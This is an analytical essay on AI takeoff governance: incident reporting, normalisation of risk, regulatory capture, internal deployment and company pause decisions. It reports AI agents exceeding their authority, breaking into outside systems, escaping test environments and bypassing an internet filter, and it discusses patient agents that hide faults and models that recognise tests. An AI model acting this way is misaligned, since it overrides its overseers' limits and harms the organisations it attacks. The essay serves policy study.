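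From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines by severity, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for some other harms. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) sees California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and as a model for the laws in New York and Illinois. Ziosi adds that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

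All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so shortening them does nothing about incidents that nobody notices. Requiring developers to look for incidents would help more. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, including attempts to get past another organisation's security. Such a requirement would have covered both of the incidents described above.

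Legal risk may discourage honest reporting. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA risks very little, whereas OpenAI's disclosures led to a subpoena. Australia may offer AI companies protection similar to what pilots get. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report in time. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harmful conduct by an AI. Parliament could do both by protecting companies that promptly report lesser incidents and reserving prosecution for serious or concealed ones, much as the FAA does.

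### How many lessons fit into a takeoff

The AI Futures Project estimates that takeoff will last 18 months. By a rough calculation, institutions could complete only one cycle of learning in that time if they took 12 months to get from an incident to a lesson that everyone has applied, but six if they took three months.

Capability also grows while people are learning. The table assumes that it doubles every four months.

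| Length of one cycle | Complete cycles in 18 months | Growth in capability during a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 8 times |
| 6 months | 3 | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 6 weeks | 12 | 1.3 times |

A slow loop therefore yields fewer lessons, and each is based on systems much weaker than those in use when the lesson takes effect. A test designed around an older model's mistakes might no longer be useful after an eightfold increase in capability, even if a monitoring rule still works.

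OpenAI's response to Hugging Face took about six weeks, which matches the fastest row in the table. But the changes applied to only one company, and some of its research was still waiting for security upgrades by then. An Australian law would be closer to the slowest row, since more than six months will have passed between the breach and the introduction of a bill. So a company might learn twelve times during a takeoff in which a legislature learns once.

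Publication can be the slowest step even where reporting is fast. California will publish anonymised incident summaries once a year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. A company could report a January incident within the 15-day deadline, but its competitors might not read about it in the state's summary until the next year. If the emergency services office sent urgent alerts, as NASA does, competitors could learn about incidents months sooner without any change to the reporting deadline.

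The table gives an upper limit, because people also have to wait for incidents. If one useful incident happened every six months, a three-month loop would still yield only three lessons. But several investigations can run at once, so the limit applies mainly to lessons that build on one another. For example, engineers cannot find out whether a safeguard works on the next model until that model exists.

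### Agents that wait

A more basic objection is that the most dangerous agents may cause no incidents to learn from. Yudkowsky's argument about concealment involves such an agent, and Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating a "treacherous turn". Until then, a developer could watch the agent for a year, find nothing wrong and conclude that its safeguards worked.

This would also bias the lessons people draw from the incidents they do see, because those incidents come from agents that conceal their actions badly or don't try to. If a developer trains each visible fault out of its models, the number of observed incidents falls whether the next model behaves better or just hides its faults better. The decline is reassuring only if the developer has another way to tell which happened.

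The other main objection is that people may be unable to learn from the first serious accident. Airlines could learn from the Dulles crash because other crews, other aircraft and the FAA were still there afterward. If an agent permanently took control from people, nobody could hold an inquiry. Yudkowsky has long argued for this reason that people must get the safety of dangerous AI right on the first critical attempt, however many attempts they have had with weaker systems.

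*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) helps show which parts of this objection are strongest. It distinguishes a severe but recoverable disaster from a permanent loss, and divides the path to catastrophe into stages that run from the first failure, through its spread, to failed intervention and failed recovery. Each stage needs its own evidence. People can learn from every stage except the last, and blocking any necessary stage reduces the danger on that path.

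This supports the usual reply that lesser incidents already show the behaviour that would matter in a catastrophe. In July some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their authority and continued anyway. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access that might be useful to the group, while others refused to take part. No agent alerted a researcher, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. The attack spread to outside systems before Hugging Face contained it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Researchers can study why the agents behaved this way without waiting for a catastrophe.

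The reply is convincing for opportunistic or careless agents, and it shows that at least some current agents fit that description. It is much weaker for patient agents. The July agents wanted to pass a test, and they wrote down their reasoning where monitors could have read it. Nothing in either case suggests that an agent had behaved well for months while waiting for a better opportunity. OpenAI warned that "Future incidents may not resemble this one".

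Researchers who want to learn about patient agents therefore have to look for them before an incident, for example by giving a model a tempting but harmless chance to misbehave. Developers can run such tests far more often than accidents occur, and a failed test does little harm. But advanced models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a model that passes could still be a patient agent.

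## Does gradual progress teach institutions or make risk seem normal?

A gradual takeoff would show people many faults in AI systems too weak to do lasting damage, but they would still have to treat those faults as a danger. Optimists expect institutions to get better at handling AI by dealing with them. Pessimists expect people to get used to the faults, and AI companies to gain influence over the rules in the meantime.

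### Practising on weaker systems

OpenAI is an influential advocate of the optimistic case. Its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains that the company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

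The same reasoning applies to politics. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI hopes that releasing weaker systems first will minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. Altman writes there that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a month after very powerful systems appear does more for regulation than a month before, because governments usually regulate in response to something. If a later month does twice as much, giving up ten early months to gain six later ones is worthwhile. Leading companies could also agree to slow down once the danger was clear, and agreement is easier while there are few of them.

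OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused a model that misbehaved during limited internal use, turned the failures into new tests, and restored access with closer monitoring.

OpenAI accepts that such lessons are "useful but not definitive" for later systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI does not make clear what it means by "continuous" and that its plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions. The ambiguity matters because continuous progress can still be too fast for legislators to keep up with.

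Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had a different complaint. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and said its statement tipped it towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If safety staff bear that burden of proof, ambiguous warnings will rarely delay a release, and gradual progress is likely to produce mostly ambiguous warnings.

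### Flying with a known fault

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside a booster rocket. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). It was 36°F (2°C) that morning. Under pressure from NASA, the company's managers overruled their engineers, who did not have enough data to persuade NASA that flying was unsafe.

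The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought NASA managers had committed misconduct by knowingly risking lives, but the agency's records changed her mind. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and each time engineers had studied the damage and tried a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated rule-breaking or warning signs as safe because no disaster follows.

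Many times, a sign of danger appeared, NASA officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, not with the original standard, so the limit on acceptable damage moved a little at a time. NASA did not notice how far it had moved between 1977 and 1986.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three ways warnings about the space shuttle lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with damaged seals would be followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced engineers they had solved the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. The rest became routine, and engineers took the repeating pattern as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA grounded the shuttle for clear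 threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying despite ambiguous ones.

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, which reinforced its leaders' belief that the vehicle was ready for routine service. This record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A run of safe AI models is even weaker evidence that the next one will be safe, because each model differs from the last, whereas NASA kept flying broadly the same design.

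Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, has highlighted an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies. Rehberger observes that these companies build on model outputs that are unpredictable and sometimes adversarial. One known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model reads and then obeys. Willison worries that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm large enough to make headlines. Companies that have so far avoided serious harm from it have the same kind of evidence that NASA had.

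A sudden danger can get more careful attention than a gradual one. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and scientists reviewed fears about the Large Hadron Collider before it started. In both cases the risk would begin at a single moment, so people knew when they needed an answer. A gradual takeoff has no such moment, so developers might take each small step without a full review, although many small risks can add up to a large one. Twenty steps with a 2% risk each carry a combined risk of about 33%.

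### The pandemic comparison

In 2020, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked whether institutions would use the time a slow takeoff gave them. She argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that the COVID-19 pandemic had offered governments the advantages people expect from a slow takeoff, and that most had wasted them.

Institutions had experience with SARS, but its lessons did not carry over well to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. They had at least a month of warning while the disease spread in China before it took hold in the West, yet most Western countries did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. They also had a chance to agree early that the problem was serious, but as late as March 2020 many people were calling the virus "just like the flu", and anyone who wanted to act sooner risked looking panicky.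 Krakovna expects something similar with AI, as people dismiss each advance as not real AI. She concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Readers disputed the comparison in the comments. One thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas AI in a slow takeoff would do a lot of visible work long before it became dangerous. Krakovna partly agreed. She replied that the response in 2020 was the better guide to a takeoff lasting months, and that the poor preparation beforehand, despite years of expert warnings, was the better guide to a slow one. She doubted that visible AI would settle the argument, because some people with a robot at home would worry more but others would say, "I don't see my household robot trying to take over the world".

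Another commenter pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but would be more than fast enough for a takeoff lasting years. He also expected the causes of misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) to change little as systems improve, so solutions found on weak systems would still work on stronger ones. He added that developers can choose not to build a dangerous system, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease. Others replied that governments had failed even at familiar problems, such as mask shortages and late lockdowns, and he accepted this.

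The two-month figure is probably too optimistic for AI. Governments could close schools and borders quickly in 2020 because they already had emergency public health powers, and few have similar powers over AI companies. The point about causes is stronger, but it depends on weak systems failing for the same reasons as powerful ones, which would not be true of patient agents.

A later comment on the post, apparently by Krakovna herself, gives evidence on both sides. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But governments generally responded to Omicron faster than to the original virus, which suggests that institutions improve with practice when a new warning resembles an earlier one.

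### How time can strengthen the companies

One reader of Krakovna's post expected AI risk to become a party-political issue, and thought a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to block a response. AI companies can also find allies to block a response. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and it does not require bribery. A rule may matter enormously to a few companies but only slightly to each member of the public, so the companies take part in every consultation while most people don't take part at all. Officials also depend on companies for information, and some hope to work for them later.

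A slow takeoff gives AI companies more time to gain political influence. As they grow, they can pay for more lobbying and hire the experts that regulators need. Their customers, investors, chip suppliers and the towns that host their data centres also gain a reason to oppose restrictions. Regulators can gain staff and knowledge over the same period, so the result depends on which side grows faster. In a takeoff of months, companies would have little time to gain new influence but would keep what they already had.

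*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers early evidence from interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. The interviews show what well-placed people feared and how they thought capture worked, but they don't show that companies changed any particular law.

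Individual cases are hard to judge because the facts usually also have an innocent explanation. In the comments on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, one commenter cited OpenAI's successful lobbying against heavy regulation in the EU as a sign of its influence. Another replied that the dispute was about whether GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 should count as "high risk", and that it was quite reasonable to say they should not.

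The events of 2026 are open to similar disagreements. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties after the heads of more than forty European companies publicly asked in 2025 for a two-year pause. But the technical standards were late, and without them companies would have had to guess how to comply. The delay also left in place the duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence that the companies building those models have captured the EU's institutions.

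In California, OpenAI opposed the stricter bill that the governor vetoed, and Anthropic endorsed its lighter successor, SB 53. A sceptic would say that the industry helped to kill the stricter bill and then welcomed a weaker one. The innocent explanation is that the experts the governor consulted after his veto emphasised transparency, and that Anthropic already published a safety framework and wanted its competitors to do the same. OpenAI's request in August for compulsory monitoring is just as ambiguous. Such a law would mainly burden OpenAI's rivals, because OpenAI had already promised to do the monitoring, but it would also have covered the incidents that embarrassed OpenAI.

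The White House accord is the hardest case to defend as regulation. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies gained public credit for safety without accepting a legal duty, and an administration that opposes strict state laws could point to an alternative. On the other hand, Congress was not close to passing a federal law, and companies could act on a voluntary agreement at once. The accord also includes outside auditors, which California's law lacks. It will look more like regulatory capture if officials use it as a reason not to legislate, and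 less so if Congress makes the audits compulsory.

AI companies can also influence safety researchers through friendship. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety researchers mix socially with company staff and know most of them to be competent and well-meaning. It claims that researchers therefore treat the companies as good-faith partners and politely ask for changes when they should oppose them. Good relations have uses, since METR could not have studied Anthropic's internal data without the company's cooperation. But a researcher who needs a company's permission for the next study has a reason to soften criticism of that company.

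### Losing control without an accident

Kulveit, who argued that continuous progress lets developers catch deception early, is also the lead author of a paper on how gradual progress could end badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, describes how humans could lose control without a sudden takeover by a hostile agent.

The argument starts from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions can manage with fewer people. A company that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on AI for administration runs more smoothly but has less reason to listen to its citizens.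 Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it. People's losses of influence reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can still influence politicians. Eventually people may lack the power to reverse the change.

A state funded by oil revenue gives some idea of the mechanism. It depends less on taxing its citizens, which many political scientists think makes it less responsive to them.

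NASA's normalisation of risk ended in a public explosion, which a commission investigated. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an event, so institutions could miss it even if they were good at learning from accidents. Disempowerment would also weaken the measures that sociotechnical safety relies on. Strikes work because employers need workers, and elections work partly because governments need the cooperation of the people who vote. A slow takeoff would give these measures more time to weaken.

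Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper along with work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms, such as manipulation and surveillance, to accumulate until society collapses. He says both accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. He thinks people would notice what was happening, argue about it, organise and resist.

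People's beliefs about AI could matter as much as AI itself. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that their bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He calls the result a "social singularity", an abrupt break in social life that people cause because they expect very powerful AI to arrive. So even if a takeoff looks gradual inside the laboratories, the public response could bring sudden conflict or regulation.

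He offers his historical examples as illustrations, not proof, and they make a better case that people will resist than that they will succeed. The US Senate's almost unanimous rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws is further evidence that people will resist. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance gets weaker as institutions come to need people less. Early resistance would then matter much more than late resistance, and normalisation is a reason to expect resistance to come late.

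### Telling learning from normalisation

Learning and normalisation can look alike for a while, because in both cases an organisation investigates a problem, makes a change and carries on. Three questions help to tell them apart.

*Do the limits get stricter or looser after an incident?* OpenAI's new rule on pausing activity after a severe alert is clearly stricter than what it had before. Its response to the long-running model is harder to classify. OpenAI writes that its first safeguards were deliberately conservative and have since been tuned to interrupt users less. That may be sensible, because staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore them, but NASA's limits also moved through adjustments that seemed sensible at the time. When OpenAI tested the safeguards on old sessions, the safeguards missed a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop.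 The command timed out, and OpenAI rated this and every other miss as low severity. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they judged seal damage by the shuttle's safe return.

Companies have loosened their general promises more clearly than their technical rules. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development early in 2026, before the summer's incidents. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's decisions as reasonable but acknowledged the pressure. Competition caused this change, so it is not evidence that Anthropic had become used to accidents,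 though it leaves less protection against them.

Laws have changed little so far. According to KQED, California's reporting requirement expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents got loose. Australia has promised stricter rules but has not yet legislated.

*Do overseers gain expertise of their own?* Everyone responsible for safety at NASA knew about the seals but relied on the project engineers to judge how serious the damage was. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests, and an independent panel inspected too rarely. After the shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, investigators called for a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for costs or schedules.

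AI oversight in 2026 falls well short of that. The EU's evaluation unit started very small, and METR studied Anthropic and OpenAI on terms the companies set. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer because its government-paid staff test models themselves, but it still needs companies to give it access. These examples suggest that independent expertise exists but is limited, and they do not show whether it is growing as fast as the companies.

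A slow takeoff also gives people time to undo what they have learned. NASA made many changes after Challenger, but Vaughan found that some planned changes were never carried out and others did not last. The new central safety office lacked the direct authority that the commission had demanded. NASA got funding for the changes at first, but the funding was later cut, along with safety staff. Many people at NASA believed that the agency had changed completely, even as it was getting used to pieces of foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle. One of those pieces destroyed Columbia, 17 years after Challenger.

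In AI, similar failures have recurred within months. Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system in April after a researcher challenged it to, then went further than asked. A long-running OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to a public website, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on the second level of its scale for loss of control and asked whether the leading companies had crossed a shared threshold of capability. If they have, the repetition partly reflects new abilities, since OpenAI's earlier models gave up when something blocked them.

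But OpenAI had a chance to apply what it had learned. By its own account, it had restored access to the long-running model, with new monitoring, several weeks before 20 July, so the monitoring was probably in place when the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI had not extended such monitoring to the hacking tests. It published that account, as support for iterative deployment, on 20 July, the same day its investigators traced the attack to its own agents. As with SARS and COVID-19, people had learned from one case but had not applied the lesson to the next.

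## Who governs AI if takeoff happens inside a company?

Nobody outside OpenAI could have pointed out that its monitoring skipped the hacking tests, because nobody outside knew what the monitoring covered. In a software-only takeoff, outsiders might know equally little about almost everything. A company's own researchers would use each new model to build the next, and the company could keep doing this without customers or a public release. Until it chose to release something, laws about released products would have little to apply to, and most of the rules in force would be the company's own.

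*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. An internal system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, and the company can apply it to its most valuable work, which is AI research. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of the strongest systems internal, possibly without ever releasing them. Researchers are the scarcest workers in AI, so the first company to automate them would gain a lead, and that lead would help it pull further ahead. It would have little reason to reveal its systems to rivals.

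In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson says the top human researchers behind the biggest advances might number only in the "double digits". A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

Events in 2026 partly support the Apollo prediction. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's November assessment listed two more, Models 3 and 4. Training of the three models ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders therefore learned of each model within about three months of the end of its training, but only because Anthropic chose to disclose the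 first and let METR describe the others.

Anthropic also kept selling new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Companies need revenue to pay for chips, so they probably won't stop selling models altogether. But a company could sell its previous model while using the newest one to build its successor, and that would be enough for takeoff to progress well beyond what the public can see.

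Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. In the first, a company uses a scheming AI, meaning one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to design new models or even to replace the safety researchers who are supposed to catch such systems. The AI could then gather access and resources without anyone noticing. In the second, rapid progress out of public view gives the company so much economic and political power that it can disrupt democratic government. Better monitoring by the company would help with the first outcome but do little about the second, because the danger there comes from the people who run the company.

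### Which laws apply before release

Most of an AI company's legal duties start when it releases a system. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require very little disclosure about internal development and use, and governments generally cannot see how companies use their own systems. Public criticism often makes companies fix released products, but the public has no product to criticize before release.

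Stix and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about the wording of the law. They examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" in most of them could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. But a regulator would still have to adopt the broader reading and defend it against a company with good lawyers, which could take longer than the takeoff.

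California's SB 53 covers internal use most directly. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly summaries. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot order a company to stop using a model, even if a summary reports serious risk.

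The EU's position is less clear. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed a set threshold of training computation, which may happen long before release. But an explanatory passage in the Act excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only for AI research might fit that exclusion, even though it could be the company's most dangerous model.

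Governments already regulate what happens inside laboratories in other industries. Stix and colleagues compare AI with dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found that rules in those areas often require risk evaluation, limits on who may handle the material, and disclosure of safety information to selected recipients. A company working with a dangerous pathogen must follow the rules even if it doesn't plan to sell it.

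### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have filled part of the gap with their own safety policies. These usually set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

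Anthropic had already dropped one of the policy's promises before 2026. In 2023 it promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company was releasing its first Level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, without having defined Level 4. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for Level 4. The remaining dispute was over warning-sign tests, which the original promise had covered and the new policy lacked. Anthropic had recorded the change, but in a marked-up document linked from its website, where few people would look.

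Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic did not want to bind itself alone and, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, believes that falling behind would itself be bad for safety. The company also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including Security Level 4, a RAND standard for resisting most attacks by the best-resourced states. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

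Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces a promise to stop in certain circumstances with sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Semafor describes this as a change from a binary trigger to a set of more flexible responses. Under the new policy, Anthropic mainly promises to explain why it is carrying on. By July it was working under version 3.4.

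Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with business. That may be too harsh, because a company that falls behind does lose influence over how others build AI. But a company can make the same argument at every threshold, and the argument gets stronger as the race gets closer, which is when a promise to stop would matter most.

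### Just below two

The new arrangement soon faced a threshold that bears directly on takeoff. Anthropic had set it at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned that by then it would have made its models much harder to steal and would be monitoring all of its AI development.

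Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind the rating than before. Models had scored too high on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks for the tests to measure further gains, so the company had to rely more on estimates of how much faster its research was going.

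METR read both the public and private versions of the report and found that they gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

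The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, which is less than two. But no measurement of research speed is accurate to 2%, so a reader who knew the figure would have concluded that the company might already be over its threshold. The public version left out this uncertainty, which was what mattered for deciding whether to act. The people who chose the wording worked for a company that would face costly duties, or at least awkward questions, if it reported a higher number.

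Over the following months, METR estimated the speed-up at about twice the old rate, which made the threshold look even closer. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote in a passage quoted by thezvi that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic then conceded the point in its filing for a stock market listing, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models, and said only that it was evaluating the implications. If this account is right, the threshold did not work as a pre-set trigger, a condition that obliges someone to act when it is met. The company crossed its threshold, or came close enough to concede the point, and the immediate result was an evaluation. Anthropic has promised further security measures, so it may yet do what it planned. The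 clearest admission came in a document for investors, which is striking because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, while no comparable law covers what they tell the public about a speed-up.

Inside Anthropic, either the responsible scaling officer or the Long-Term Benefit Trust might have pressed for a plainer statement. The officer oversees the policy, but the current officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder of the company. The Trust is a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board. In a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) noted that the Trust could have asked for an outside review of it but had not. METR still carried out reviews, because the company invited it to.

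### What made companies stop

Although Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, both it and OpenAI paused some work that summer. OpenAI first did so after investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents on 20 July. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepared its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into real organisations during tests.

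OpenAI's later pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that probed US government websites in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

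OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

| Decision | Trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Hugging Face attack | Announced 29 days after OpenAI identified its agents |
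| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | Hugging Face attack | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests | Models' break-ins during tests | Described 32 days after Anthropic disclosed the break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models | Agent gets past an internet filter | Within five days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's limits | Reported on 28 September |

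Each company made these decisions itself. The speed of the decisions is the best argument for company governance. No legislature could have stopped a training run within five days of an incident, and in late November the European Commission was still asking companies for information about the summer's events. OpenAI also stopped the September run because of something outsiders could not have seen.

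The triggers were all things a model had done or failed to do in a test, not rates of progress. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, managers have a specific problem to fix and know roughly when they have fixed it. The only obvious response to a speed-up of 1.97 is to slow down, which competition discourages. Five decisions at two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is worrying because the warning in a smooth software-only takeoff might be a speed-up that keeps rising while every model behaves well.

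The pauses also varied in how much they affected internal use. Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from the public protected customers, but it would not by itself have prevented OpenAI's researchers from using the model to build the next one. The September pause did affect internal work because it covered tool use, and an AI can do little research if it can't run code or search files. Limits on how a company's own staff can use its newest model are therefore better evidence that it has slowed a takeoff than release dates are.

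The companies also decide when to restart a run. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and an agent got past the internet filter 23 days later. That doesn't prove it restarted too early, since the failure may have had a different cause. But only OpenAI could judge beforehand whether its safeguards were ready, and it was losing money each day the run was stopped.

### How much insiders know

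Company insiders have full information in principle, as supporters of company governance say, but they can still miss problems. OpenAI's managers missed what another of the company's teams had seen in May. Anthropic found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had failed to run on 133 million chats with contractors, a gap that The Next Web dates from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later changed its rating of the risk, and it disclosed the failure, which no outsider could have discovered.

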